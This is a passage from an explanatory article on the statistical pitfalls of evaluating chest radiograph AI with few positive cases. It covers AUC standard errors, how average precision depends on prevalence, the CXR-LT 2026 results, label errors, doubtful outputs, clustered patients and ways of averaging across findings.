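| Mass | IU-Xray | 2,561 | 6 | 3.6% |
| Fibrosis | IU-Xray | 2,561 | 13 | 2.1% |
| Pneumothorax | IU-Xray | 2,561 | 16 | 5.3% |
| Pneumothorax | VinDr-CXR | 3,000 | 18 | 5.3% |
| Pleural thickening | IU-Xray | 2,561 | 20 | 16.7% |
| Infiltration | Jinling | 161,056 | 21 | 12.9% |

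In the first seven rows, a model reaches 95% sensitivity only by catching every case.

The study reports a 95% interval from 1,000 bootstrap resamples for each result, but resampling does not solve the problem of a threshold that depends on one radiograph. About 63% of resamples include the lowest-scoring positive case, and with so few cases the threshold then stays the same. In the other 37% the threshold rises, which raises specificity. The threshold never falls, because a resample cannot include a positive case that scores lower than the lowest one in the test set. With three positive cases, though, the next positive radiograph has a one-in-four chance of scoring below all of them. The lower end of the interval is therefore much too close to the measured specificity.

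### Why grouping by prevalence does not solve the problem

Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the stability of these statistics depends on the number of positive cases, and that with so few the estimates are "dominated by sampling noise". They therefore divided the findings into common and rare at 1% prevalence, and reported the two groups separately in one of their analyses.

The boundary between rare and common findings does not separate the unstable results from the stable ones. Each finding is classified by its average prevalence across the datasets that label it, and by that measure every finding in the table above is common. The ten findings classified as rare have between 57 and 1,514 positive cases each, because all ten come from two very large datasets, Jinling and PadChest. The rare group was meant to isolate sampling noise, but it therefore includes none of the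 smallest counts.

Classifying each combination of finding and dataset separately would help only a little, because 1% of the radiographs is about 1,600 cases in Jinling but four in the CheXpert test set. At the prevalences in the study, the CheXpert set has about five fractures, seven pneumothoraces and ten pneumonias, all above the 1% line, and 23 of the 32 combinations below the line have at least 55 positive cases. Grouping by prevalence does suit PPV, which depends on prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a model with 95% sensitivity and 37% specificity has a PPV of 0.8%, however precisely one measures it. To assess stability, the grouping should use the number of positive cases. Xu and colleagues have published that number for every result, so anyone can redo the analysis.

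### The standard error of an AUC

To calculate AUC, every positive case is paired with every negative one. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the positive case has the higher score, with ties counting half. Ten positive cases and 990 negatives make 9,900 pairs, but these are far from independent. The AUC is also the average, across the positive cases, of the share of negatives that each one outscores. With ten positive cases, it is an average of ten numbers, and adding negatives makes each number more precise but doesn't add to the ten.

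A formula that James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982 puts a number on this. For an AUC of A, with n positive cases and m negatives, the standard error is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (nm)},

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the probability that two random positive cases both outscore the same negative, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) the probability that one positive case outscores two random negatives.

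With 10 positive cases and 990 negatives, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.0654. Ten times as many negatives reduce it only to 0.0653, while ten times as many positive cases reduce it to 0.021. With ten positive cases, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the AUC runs from 0.77 to 1.03, which extends past the maximum of 1, as the Wald interval for sensitivity can.

The formula assumes that the score distributions have a particular shape. Consider an AI for which 80% of positive cases are obvious and outscore every negative, while the other 20% are invisible and get random scores. Its AUC is also 0.90, but with ten positive cases and many negatives the standard error is 0.075. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) uses a cruder rule that avoids the assumption. It takes the standard error to be at most about 1/(2√N), where N is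 the size of the smaller class, and uses this limit to decide which prediction tasks have enough cases to include. The limit is 0.079 for forty cases and 0.158 for ten. For a good AI, the actual standard error is usually less than half the limit.

A small number of positive cases, rather than rarity itself, makes an AUC unstable. Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, examined whether the bias and variance of AUC depend on the number of events (here, positive cases) or on the event rate. The Hanley-McNeil formula suggests that the variance depends on the number. The AUC is therefore more precise for a finding with 0.1% prevalence and 200 positive cases in a test set of 200,000 than for one with 5% prevalence and ten positive cases in a test set of 200.

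### When the AUC is exactly 1

If every positive case outscores every negative, the AUC is 1. With A = 1, both Q₁ and Q₂ are also 1, every term in the formula is zero, and the interval is 1 to 1. The bootstrap gives the same answer, since any resample of perfectly separated scores is still perfectly separated. (A published evaluation from Madrid includes such an interval.)

An imperfect AI can get a perfect AUC when the test has few positive cases. The AI with the obvious and invisible cases has a true AUC of 0.90, but with three positive cases there is a 51% chance that all three are obvious. The measured AUC is then 1, with an interval of 1 to 1, however many negatives the test includes. With ten positive cases, the chance that all are obvious is still 11%.

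The binomial interval for a perfect score gives a rough substitute. If all ten positive cases in a test set outscore every negative, the true share of positive cases that would do so could still be as low as 69%. If the other 31% got random scores, the AUC would be about 0.85. With three positive cases, the same calculation gives 0.65.

### Why average precision falls with prevalence

Average precision penalizes false alarms near the top of the ranking more heavily than AUC does. The radiographs are ranked from the highest score to the lowest, and precision is calculated at each positive case as the share of radiographs down to that point that have the finding. Average precision is the mean of these values. If there is only one positive case, it equals one divided by that case's rank, so it is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth.

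*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) points out that changing the ratio of positive to negative cases does not change sensitivity, specificity or AUC. Precision, also called PPV, falls as a finding becomes rarer. If the finding becomes ten times rarer, each positive case has roughly ten times as many negatives ranked above it, even though the AI separates the two groups as well as before.

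For the AI with the bell-shaped scores and an AUC of 0.90, average precision changes as follows:

| Prevalence | AUC | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.04 |

Real models show the same pattern. In *Med-AR*, Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) divided the findings in several archives into three groups by their number of training images. On MIMIC-CXR, their larger model had a mean AUC of 0.892 for the most frequent group, 0.903 for the middle one and 0.897 for the rarest. The area under its precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision, fell from 0.443 to 0.244 and then 0.144. On CheXpert, the AUC was slightly higher for the rarest group than for the most frequent one, but the area under the precision-recall curve was less than a third as large. Someone who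 saw only the precision-recall results would conclude that the model was much worse at rare findings.

Average precision is still a useful measure, because a radiologist reviewing the flagged images cares about false alarms, and a rare finding produces more of them for each true case. But average precision cannot show whether an AI recognizes rare findings less well than common ones.

### CXR-LT 2026

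CXR-LT is a series of public competitions on long-tailed chest radiograph data that ranks entries by average precision. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the third edition. Teams trained on 142,928 radiographs from the Spanish PadChest archive, with labels from reports, and the organizers tested their models on images whose labels radiologists had reviewed. Task 1 covered 30 labels on 1,400 test images. Task 2 covered six findings for which the teams had no training labels, with 305 test images from PadChest and 79 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

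The positive cases for Task 2 were very unevenly distributed:

| Finding | PadChest images (of 305) | NIH images (of 79) | Winning team's average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoliosis (curved spine) | 245 | 28 | 0.878 |
| Goiter (enlarged thyroid) | 25 | 11 | 0.617 |
| Bulla (large air pocket in the lung) | 15 | 21 | 0.640 |
| Adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) | 10 | 15 | 0.305 |
| Osteopenia (low bone density) | 13 | 1 | 0.127 |
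| Infarction (tissue dead from lost blood supply) | 0 | 3 | 0.023 |

The scores appear to pool both sets of images, since only the NIH set has any infarctions. If so, scoliosis is present on 71% of the images, and a random ranking would score about 0.71, higher than the third-placed team's 0.606. For infarction, a random ranking would average 0.022, which is above the prevalence of 0.008 because, with so few cases, one sometimes lands near the top by luck. The three teams scored 0.023, 0.012 and 0.020. The infarction score is based on only three cases but counts for one sixth of each team's overall score.

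Dong and colleagues calculated their intervals from 1,000 bootstrap resamples. Average precision is undefined without positive cases, so when a resample had no positive case of a finding, they left that finding out of the average for that resample. If a finding has three cases in 79 images, the chance that a resample has none of them is (76/79)^79, or about 5%. For osteopenia, with one case, the chance is 37%. The average therefore covers fewer than six findings in about 40% of resamples of the NIH set.

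Leaving out a hard finding raises the average. With 384 pooled images, infarction is again missing from about 5% of resamples, and the last column below shows roughly how its absence changes each team's score.

| Team | Mean average precision | 95% interval | Mean without infarction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVMAIL x MIHL | 0.432 | 0.390 to 0.523 | 0.513 |
| Cool Peace | 0.311 | 0.278 to 0.380 | 0.370 |
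| Zuang | 0.224 | 0.204 to 0.278 | 0.264 |

Only 2.5% of resamples exceed the upper end of a 95% interval. About 5% of resamples lack infarction and score much higher as a result, so they probably largely determine the upper end. In all three rows, the upper end is only slightly above the mean without infarction. If this explanation is right, the top of each interval mostly reflects a change in what is being averaged.

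The bootstrap also inflates average precision in a second way. Suppose a finding has a single positive case, ranked tenth, so its average precision is 0.1. A resample that includes this case often includes it two or three times, and the extra copies raise the precision. Across all the resamples that include the case, the mean average precision is about 0.16. This bias may explain why some Task 1 scores are near the bottom of their intervals, such as the runner-up's 0.483, with an interval of 0.473 to 0.543. André and colleagues found that the "basic" bootstrap, which flips the interval around the estimate, usually has the worst coverage of the bootstrap methods they tried, but the best for average precision averaged over classes. Flipping the interval would correct for an upward bias.

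In Task 1, the same team won with 0.585, a lead of ten points. Nearly all of the lead comes from the six findings that the organizers class as very rare. Judging by the group averages, these are emphysema, azygos lobe (a harmless variant of the right lung), pneumothorax, hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung), subcutaneous emphysema (air under the skin) and pneumoperitoneum. Across the other 24 labels, the winner averages 0.525 and the runner-up 0.521. For hydropneumothorax, the six teams scored 1.000, 0.013, 0.003, 0.167, 0.009 and 0.008. A single positive case would produce scores like these if the winner ranked it first and the fourth-placed team ranked it sixth. The winner may well have a better method for rare findings, but these few images are weak evidence for it.

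### Are rare findings harder for AI?

Dong and colleagues conclude that performance consistently declines as findings become rarer, and that current methods still learn the visual patterns of rare abnormalities poorly. The five best teams had mean average precision of 0.66 to 0.74 for common findings (above 10% prevalence) and 0.36 to 0.47 for rare ones (0.1% to 1%). The winning team, however, scored higher on the very rare group (0.826) than on the common one (0.734).

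The drop in average precision does not support the conclusion about visual patterns, because lower prevalence alone could cause it. If an AI's AUC stayed at 0.90, its average precision would fall from 0.74 at 20% prevalence to 0.20 at 1%, a steeper drop than any of those five teams had. Elsewhere in the paper, Dong and colleagues report that all three Task 2 teams scored higher on the NIH images than on the PadChest ones, and warn that average precision is sensitive to prevalence, which differs between the two sets. Bulla, for example, appears on 27% of the NIH images and 5% of the PadChest ones. The warning applies equally to the comparison between common and rare findings.

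AUC is a fairer measure for this purpose, and it gives mixed results. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, a paper from October, sorted the 14 findings in the ChestX-ray14 archive by their number of training images and trained three kinds of network. The mean AUC rose with rarity in all three:

| Group in ChestX-ray14 | Training images per finding | Mean AUC across three networks |
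| --- | --- | --- |
| Most frequent (4 findings) | 4,214 to 12,375 | 0.73 to 0.76 |
| Middle (5 findings) | 1,542 to 3,634 | 0.77 to 0.81 |
| Rarest (5 findings) | 128 to 1,279 | 0.81 to 0.83 |

On CheXpert, the same code gave the opposite trend, from 0.837 for the most frequent group to 0.777 for the rarest. Qiu suggests that the trends differ because different findings are common in each dataset. In ChestX-ray14, the most frequent finding is infiltration, a vague term for hazy areas in the lung. It is also the hardest, with an AUC of about 0.7. The rarest group includes visually distinctive findings.

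The choice of labels can reverse the trend even within one archive. Prabhu and colleagues used 115 labels for CheXpert, where Qiu used 13, and their larger model had a higher AUC for the rarest third (0.879) than for the most frequent third (0.857). On PadChest, their models did best on the rarest group by both measures. However, the team had kept only the 29 most frequent of 174 labels, so findings in the "rarest" group could appear in up to about 2% of training images.

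Xu and colleagues report that rare findings remained difficult for most of their models, as measured by specificity, which does not automatically fall with prevalence. But each of their ten rare findings appears in only one dataset, seven of them in Jinling, so the comparison mixes the effect of rarity with differences between hospitals. The clearest pattern in their results is that specificity was lower for more localized findings. At 95% sensitivity, mean specificity was 0.34 for diffuse findings such as edema, 0.23 for regional ones and 0.15 for small, focal ones such as nodules and fractures.

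AI does not seem to rank rare findings consistently worse than common ones, and a finding's visibility appears to matter at least as much as its frequency. But rarity in training can still do harm that AUC does not detect. In the balanced test sets of Holste and colleagues, where prevalence could not affect the results, the standard method still got almost every rare-class image wrong. That method had to pick one class per image, so a network that gave rare classes low scores on every image would fail even if its scores for each class ranked the images well. Such a network could have a high AUC for a rare finding and almost no sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold would fix this, but choosing the new threshold requires positive cases.

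## Label errors, doubtful outputs and repeated patients

The confidence intervals described so far assume that the labels are right, that no outputs are missing and that each positive case comes from a different patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic software, warns in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that intervals cover only the uncertainty from selecting subjects, and that adding subjects does not reduce bias. A few wrong labels or missing outputs hardly matter among hundreds of positive cases, but even one can greatly change the result when there are only four.

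### When most of the recorded positives are false

Suppose that four of 1,000 radiographs show a pneumothorax, and that the reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. On average, the reference standard labels 3.6 of the four true cases as positive, but it also labels about five of the other 996 radiographs as positive. Of the 8.6 positive labels, 58% are therefore false.

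Now test an AI that has a true sensitivity of 90% and flags 2% of radiographs without a pneumothorax. It flags 3.24 of the 3.6 true positives and 0.1 of the five false ones, so it appears to detect 3.34 out of 8.58, or 39%. Nearly all of its apparent misses are radiographs on which the AI was right and the label was wrong. In general,

apparent sensitivity = w × sensitivity + (1 − w) × false-positive rate,

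where w is the share of recorded positives that truly have the finding. The formula assumes that the AI and the reference standard make their errors independently. The next table applies it to the same AI and the same reference standard at other prevalences.

| Prevalence | True positives recorded per 1,000 | False positives recorded per 1,000 | Share of recorded positives that are false | Apparent sensitivity of the AI |
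| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 180 | 4.0 | 2% | 88% |
| 5% | 45 | 4.8 | 10% | 82% |
| 1% | 9 | 5.0 | 35% | 59% |
| 0.4% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 58% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 5.0 | 85% | 15% |

*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same pattern, in which the gap between measured and true sensitivity grows as prevalence falls. A larger test set does not close this gap. With 100,000 radiographs and 400 true cases, the apparent sensitivity is still 39%, and the 95% interval narrows to 36–42%, far below the true 90%.

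The four true cases (10%) that the reference standard misses have little effect on the AI's apparent sensitivity, which would rise only to 41% if the standard caught them all. The standard's false positives matter much more, because there are 249 negative radiographs for every positive one. To keep false labels below a tenth of the recorded positives, the standard would need a specificity of about 99.96%, or one false positive in 2,500 negative radiographs.

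But the AI's errors are often not independent of the errors in the labels. Both the radiologist and the AI may mistake a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung. If the AI in the example also flagged all five falsely labeled radiographs, its apparent sensitivity would be 96%, higher than the true 90%. Shared misses also inflate the figure, because when the reference standard misses a faint case, the AI's failure to detect it isn't counted as a miss. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the reference test misses half of the true cases. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% has an apparent sensitivity of 80% if the two tests' errors are independent, and 96% if they are moderately correlated (0.4) among people with the disease. Without better labels, a tester can't tell whether the measured sensitivity is too low or too high.

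### Errors in real labels

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked 50 radiographs for each label in ChestX-ray14, whose labels came from a keyword search of radiology reports. The finding was at least plausible for 94% of the hernia labels, 90% of the pneumothorax labels and 14% of the emphysema labels. The search had labelled subcutaneous emphysema (air under the skin) as emphysema, a lung disease. An AI that recognized only the lung disease would have had a measured sensitivity of roughly 14% on these labels.

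The hernia result shows that labels for a rare finding can be accurate. Hernia was the rarest label, on fewer than 0.5% of the radiographs. If only 6% of those labels are false, the search mislabeled fewer than three in 10,000 of the radiographs without a hernia. Radiologists seldom mention a hernia unless they see one. But the search also missed many hernias, and the 94% doesn't count those because it comes only from radiographs labeled with a hernia.

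Uncertain wording in reports can also change how many examinations count as positive. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, tested models on 1,349 chest examinations with labels that software had extracted from the reports. Edema was present in 45 examinations when they counted uncertain mentions as positive, but in only 20 when they counted them as negative. For pleural effusion, the count changed only from 66 to 60. An interval calculated from either edema count would not account for the doubt about 25 of the 45 examinations.

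### More readers, or a CT scan

Majority votes remove false positives very effectively if the readers err independently. With three readers, each as good as the reference standard in the example, a majority would label an average of fewer than 0.1 of the 996 negative radiographs as positive, and the AI's apparent sensitivity would be 88%. In practice, the gain is smaller because readers share training and tend to misread the same images. Requiring agreement can also exclude difficult cases, as the selection of studies for REVEAL-CXR probably did.

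Rechecking only the radiographs on which the AI and the reference standard disagree takes less work. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* compared an AI with radiologists' reports on 23,251 radiographs and, as an exploratory analysis, used CT scans to check some of the disagreements. Such a review can show which of the two is right more often, but FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from it, because nobody checks the cases where they agree and may both be wrong. If the AI in the example repeated all five false positives, correcting only the disagreements would still leave its apparent sensitivity at 96%.

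CT can resolve many findings that are uncertain on a radiograph, but using it as the reference standard also changes what the test measures. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, compared two commercial tools on 1,707 radiographs from patients who also had a CT. For findings that change quickly, such as pneumothorax, they allowed at most two days between the examinations. Radiologists found 3,573 abnormalities on the CT scans but could see only 55.4% of them on the radiographs. The researchers calculated sensitivity using only these visible abnormalities.

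The CT scans showed 26 pneumothoraces, of which 20 were visible on the radiograph. One tool detected 12 of the 20 (60%) and the other 17 (85%). If both tools missed the six invisible ones, their sensitivities for all pneumothoraces on CT would be 46% and 65%. The sensitivities based on the 20 visible pneumothoraces are a fairer test of the software, but a hospital estimating how many pneumothoraces it will miss by relying on radiographs needs the ones based on all 26.

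Hindsight affects judgments of what is visible on a radiograph, because a radiologist who has just seen a pneumothorax on CT will find it more easily there. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, in which one algorithm had a sensitivity of 69.6% against CT-based labels and 82.7% against labels from a consensus reading of the radiographs. CT reports can also be uncertain. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* counted findings as positive even when the CT report described them as probable, suspicious or possible.

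Patients who get a CT are also a selected group. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* included only patients with a CT from the same visit. Someone with a large, obvious pneumothorax may go straight to treatment without a CT, and someone whose radiograph looks normal may go home. The remaining patients are likely to include a higher proportion of puzzling cases than an ordinary emergency department sees.

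### The Madrid emergency study

Some commercial tools can return "doubtful" as well as "positive" or "negative". Many testers leave the doubtful results out of their analysis.

López Alcolea, Fernández Alfonso and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, tested the AI product Arterys Chest MICA on 784 emergency patients at a hospital in Madrid. The reference standard was a single senior radiologist's reading, without CT. After excluding all doubtful outputs, the study reported a sensitivity of 100% for both pneumothorax (95% interval 15.8% to 100%) and fracture (59% to 100%).

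The paper does not give the fractions behind these percentages, but its tables contain enough to reconstruct them. The radiologist found three pneumothoraces. The AI gave nine doubtful answers for pneumothorax, and one of them (11.11%) was a positive case. Excluding it leaves two, and an exact interval for two out of two starts at 15.8%, as reported. For fracture, there were ten positive cases, and three of them were among the AI's 19 doubtful answers (15.79%). An exact interval for the remaining seven out of seven starts at 59.0%. The reported PPV of 41.2% also fits, as it equals 7/17. The same method reproduces the reported sensitivities for the other findings.

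| Finding | Positive cases | Of these, AI doubtful | Sensitivity without doubtful outputs (as reported) | Doubtful counted as a miss | Doubtful counted as a detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax | 3 | 1 | 2/2 (100%) | 2/3 (67%) | 3/3 (100%) |
| Fracture | 10 | 3 | 7/7 (100%) | 7/10 (70%) | 10/10 (100%) |
| Lung nodule | 20 | 8 | 4/12 (33%) | 4/20 (20%) | 12/20 (60%) |
| Pleural effusion | 71 | 9 | 37/62 (60%) | 37/71 (52%) | 46/71 (65%) |
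| Lung opacity | 112 | 30 | 62/82 (76%) | 62/112 (55%) | 92/112 (82%) |

If a doubtful answer counts as a miss, the exact interval is 9% to 99% for pneumothorax and 35% to 93% for fracture. The study's AUC of 1 for pneumothorax, with an interval of 1 to 1, also excludes doubtful answers, so it is based on the same two cases. With three positive cases and one reader, one wrong label would affect a third of the positive cases.

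López Alcolea and colleagues correctly emphasize that few of the doubtful answers turned out to be positive, apart from those for nodules, but the effect on sensitivity depends on how many of the positive cases were doubtful. The AI was doubtful about three of the ten fractures and only 16 of the 774 patients without one (2%). Leaving out doubtful answers therefore removes a far larger share of the positive cases than of the negative ones, and the positive cases removed are probably the hardest.

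Excluding doubtful outputs also distorts the comparison with the radiology resident who read the same radiographs. The abstract gives a sensitivity of 100% for both the AI and the resident. But the resident had no doubtful answers for fracture or pneumothorax and detected all ten fractures and all three pneumothoraces, whereas the AI's percentages are based on seven fractures and two pneumothoraces.

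Excluding doubtful readings can favor the human readers instead. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnosis of non-displaced femoral neck fractures*, radiologists called 160 of 197 fractures positive, were doubtful about 22 and missed 15. Their reported sensitivity of 91.4% matches 160/175, so it appears to leave out the doubtful readings. Counting those as misses would lower it to 81.2%. The AI was doubtful about only six fractures, so the same change would lower its sensitivity less, from 99.0% to 95.9%.

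### When "doubtful" should count as a detection

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, recommend grouping inconclusive results with the positives or the negatives according to what would happen to the patient. Their example is a CT test for bladder cancer in which 15% of the results were inconclusive. With those results excluded, sensitivity was 94%, specificity 100% and PPV 99%. Patients with an inconclusive scan would need a further examination, as would those with a positive one. When the inconclusive results are therefore counted as positive, sensitivity is 95%, specificity 83% and PPV 58%.

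The Madrid software outlined doubtful findings with a dashed box that both the radiologists and the ordering physicians could see. If a doctor takes a second look at every box, a doubtful answer on a true fracture counts as a detection, and sensitivity for fracture is ten out of ten. A doubtful answer would also count as a detection in a system that sets radiographs aside as normal only if the AI answers "negative". But if a hospital uses the AI to prioritise urgent radiographs and only a "positive" answer moves one up the queue, a true pneumothorax marked doubtful waits with the rest and counts as a miss.

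If doubtful answers count as detections when the finding is present, they must also count as false alarms when it is absent. In the Madrid study, this makes little difference for pneumothorax, with eight false alarms among 781 patients. For lung opacity, it adds 140 false alarms, which lowers specificity from 95% to 75% and PPV from 71% to 36%. No hospital could get the sensitivity from one way of counting together with the specificity from the other.

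The FDA suggests reporting performance twice, once counting equivocal results as positive and once counting them as negative. A stricter rule, "intention to diagnose", counts every doubtful answer as an error whether or not the finding is present. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends this rule to avoid overestimating accuracy. For fractures in Madrid, the rule gives a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 96.6%. These figures seem too harsh to describe how the software works in practice, but they are a useful lower limit.

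Products use different thresholds for a "doubtful" result. Christensen, Elsoe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures*, tested software that returns "DOUBT" when its confidence is above 0.10 and "YES" when it is above 0.90. *An overview of the performance of AI in fracture detection* describes another product in which "Doubt" starts at 50%, and counts "Doubt" results as positive.

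Christensen and colleagues also excluded doubtful answers from their main analysis, but this hardly affected sensitivity. The software gave doubtful answers for two of 193 hip fractures, and sensitivity stayed between 96.4% and 97.4% however these were counted. It gave doubtful answers for 50 of 346 patients without a fracture, and specificity ranged from 74% to 88% depending on how those were counted. The software in Madrid may have been more likely to give doubtful answers for fractures, or its three doubtful answers in ten fractures may be partly due to chance, since the exact 95% confidence interval for that share is 7% to 65%.

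### Several radiographs of one patient

Hospital patients often have more than one radiograph, and someone with a pneumothorax may have one every day until the lung re-expands. If the AI detects the pneumothorax on Monday, it will probably detect it on Tuesday too, since the anatomy and often the appearance are nearly the same, so the second radiograph adds less information than one from a new patient would.

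The design effect measures this loss. If each patient contributes m radiographs, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the correlation between the AI's results on two radiographs of the same patient. It is 0 if the two results are no more alike than results from different patients and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of radiographs by the design effect gives the effective number of independent cases.

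Suppose a test set has 20 radiographs with a pneumothorax, four from each of five patients, and ρ, the correlation between results from the same patient, is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 20 radiographs provide about as much information as eight independent cases. If the AI detects all 20, the lower end of the exact 95% interval for sensitivity is 83% for 20 independent cases but about 63% for eight. If ρ is 1, the effective number of cases is five and the lower end is 48%.

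*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values of ρ between 0 and 0.2 for groups such as seminar classes. Two radiographs of the same patient taken a day apart are surely more alike than two students in a seminar. But ρ is almost impossible to estimate with few positive patients, so any value a tester uses is largely a guess.

The formula assumes that every patient has the same number of radiographs. In ChestX-ray14, Oakden-Rayner found that the 7% of patients with more than ten radiographs accounted for 45% of the images, and that 18 patients had more than 100 each. Suppose that 20 positive radiographs come from ten patients, one with 11 radiographs and nine with one each, and that ρ is again 0.5. Using the average of two radiographs per patient, the formula gives 13 effective cases, but the correct number is about five because one patient supplies more than half of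 the radiographs. Keeping only one radiograph per patient would give ten independent cases and a more precise estimate, even though it discards half of the positive radiographs.

In larger test sets, the usual remedy is to bootstrap by patient instead of by radiograph, keeping each patient's images together. Shahid and Iqbal did this because their 1,349 examinations came from 1,136 patients. *Methods for calculating sensitivity and specificity of clustered data* (Genders, Spronk and colleagues, 2012) describes several alternatives. Many rely on large-sample approximations and become unreliable with few positive patients. When Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues compared 12 of 20 pneumothoraces with 17 of 20, an exact test that ignored clustering gave a p-value of 0.063, while a method that accounted for it gave 0.02. The team judged the second result unstable and did not treat the difference as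 significant. For a rare finding, using one radiograph per patient and an exact interval seems safer.

An analysis can account for repeated patients only if the data show which radiographs come from the same patient. The 3,000 radiographs in the test set of VinDr-CXR, a public archive, have no patient identifiers, so *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) treated each one as a separate patient.

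### Obvious and subtle cases

Some cases of a finding are much harder to detect than others. López Alcolea and colleagues note that their AI was accurate on large and moderate pleural effusions but less accurate on subtle ones. For lung nodules, Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues cite an experiment with artificial chests in which radiologists detected 82% of nodules measuring 10 mm, 66% at 8 mm and 14% at 5 mm. Measured sensitivity for nodules therefore depends heavily on the nodule sizes in the test set.

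If the positive cases are a random sample of those the AI will be used on, the ordinary confidence interval already accounts for chance variation in the mix of easy and hard cases. It does not account for a test set drawn from a different mix. In ChestX-ray14, Oakden-Rayner found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Many of them showed no other sign of a pneumothorax, so an AI could score well by recognizing the tube. If it detected 98% of the cases with a drain and 60% of those without, its sensitivity would be about 90% on this mix but only 60% on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. The dataset's pneumothorax labels were also less accurate on radiographs without a drain, where only 60% were correct, compared with 90% overall.

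Testers can check for this by calculating sensitivity separately for patients with and without a drain, but only if they have enough of both. Ten positive cases from such an archive would include two without a drain on average, and about one sample in nine would include none. Even if the AI detected both cases in a sample with two, the exact confidence interval for its sensitivity on patients without a drain would again start at 16%.

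## Averages across findings and comparisons between hospitals

When testers have only two or three positive cases of most findings, they often average the results across findings. The average looks more reliable than the separate figures, but the two usual ways of calculating it give rare findings very different weights.

### Macro-averages and pooling

A macro-average is the unweighted mean of the results for the separate findings. Pooling, which machine learning researchers call micro-averaging, combines the positive cases of all findings and calculates the share that the AI detected. Suppose an AI detects 80 of 100 pleural effusions, 10 of 20 lung nodules and the only pneumothorax in a test set. Its macro-average sensitivity is the mean of 80%, 50% and 100%, or 77%. Its pooled sensitivity is 91/121, or 75%. If it had missed the pneumothorax, the macro-average would have been 43% and the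 pooled figure 74%.

One radiograph can move a macro-average by 33 points, while a pooled figure barely changes even if the AI misses every pneumothorax. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* reports a pooled sensitivity of 73.0% for a commercial system that checks for eight findings. Consolidation and lung opacity accounted for 498 of the 1,232 positive cases, and pneumothorax for 65. The pooled figure does not show that the system's sensitivity was 90.8% for pneumothorax but 58.0% for pulmonary edema.

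A short formula shows how much precision a macro-average loses. Suppose there are K findings, finding i has nᵢ positive cases, the true sensitivity is p for all of them, and the results are independent. The standard error of the macro-average is then

SE = (1/K) × √(p(1 − p) × Σ 1/nᵢ),

which is the standard error of a single sensitivity measured on K²/Σ(1/nᵢ) positive cases. For 100 effusions, 20 nodules and one pneumothorax, that comes to 9/1.06, or between eight and nine cases. The test set has 121.

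Confidence intervals for macro-averages are also less reliable than those for pooled figures. When every image belongs to exactly one class, accuracy is the same as pooled sensitivity, and balanced accuracy is the macro-averaged version. In tasks with two to six classes, André and colleagues found that percentile bootstrap intervals for accuracy reached about 94% coverage with around 50 images, while those for balanced accuracy needed about three times as many. The intervals are probably even less reliable for a radiograph system with dozens of overlapping findings, some with a single case.

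The choice of average can change how a developer sets thresholds. The F1 score combines sensitivity and PPV into one number (their harmonic mean). *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) shows that an AI that has learned nothing about a rare finding gets its highest macro-averaged F1 by flagging the finding on every radiograph and its highest pooled F1 by never flagging it, although neither policy helps patients.

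A macro-average shows how well the AI does on the typical finding on the list, and pooling shows the share of abnormalities it catches in one particular mix of patients. Neither accounts for how much worse it is to miss a pneumothorax than a curved spine.

### The Catalan primary care study

ChestEye, made by Oxipit, can report 75 conditions on a chest radiograph. Miró Catalina, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, tested it at a primary care center in Catalonia in 2022. The reference standard was the radiologist's routine report, from which general practitioners extracted the diagnoses without seeing the images. The study protocol, *Developing an Artificial Intelligence Model for Reading Chest X-rays*, gave an expected sample of about 600 radiographs, but 471 patients agreed to take part, and technical problems and unusable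 reports cut the sample to 278. The radiologist saw no abnormality on 144 of them.

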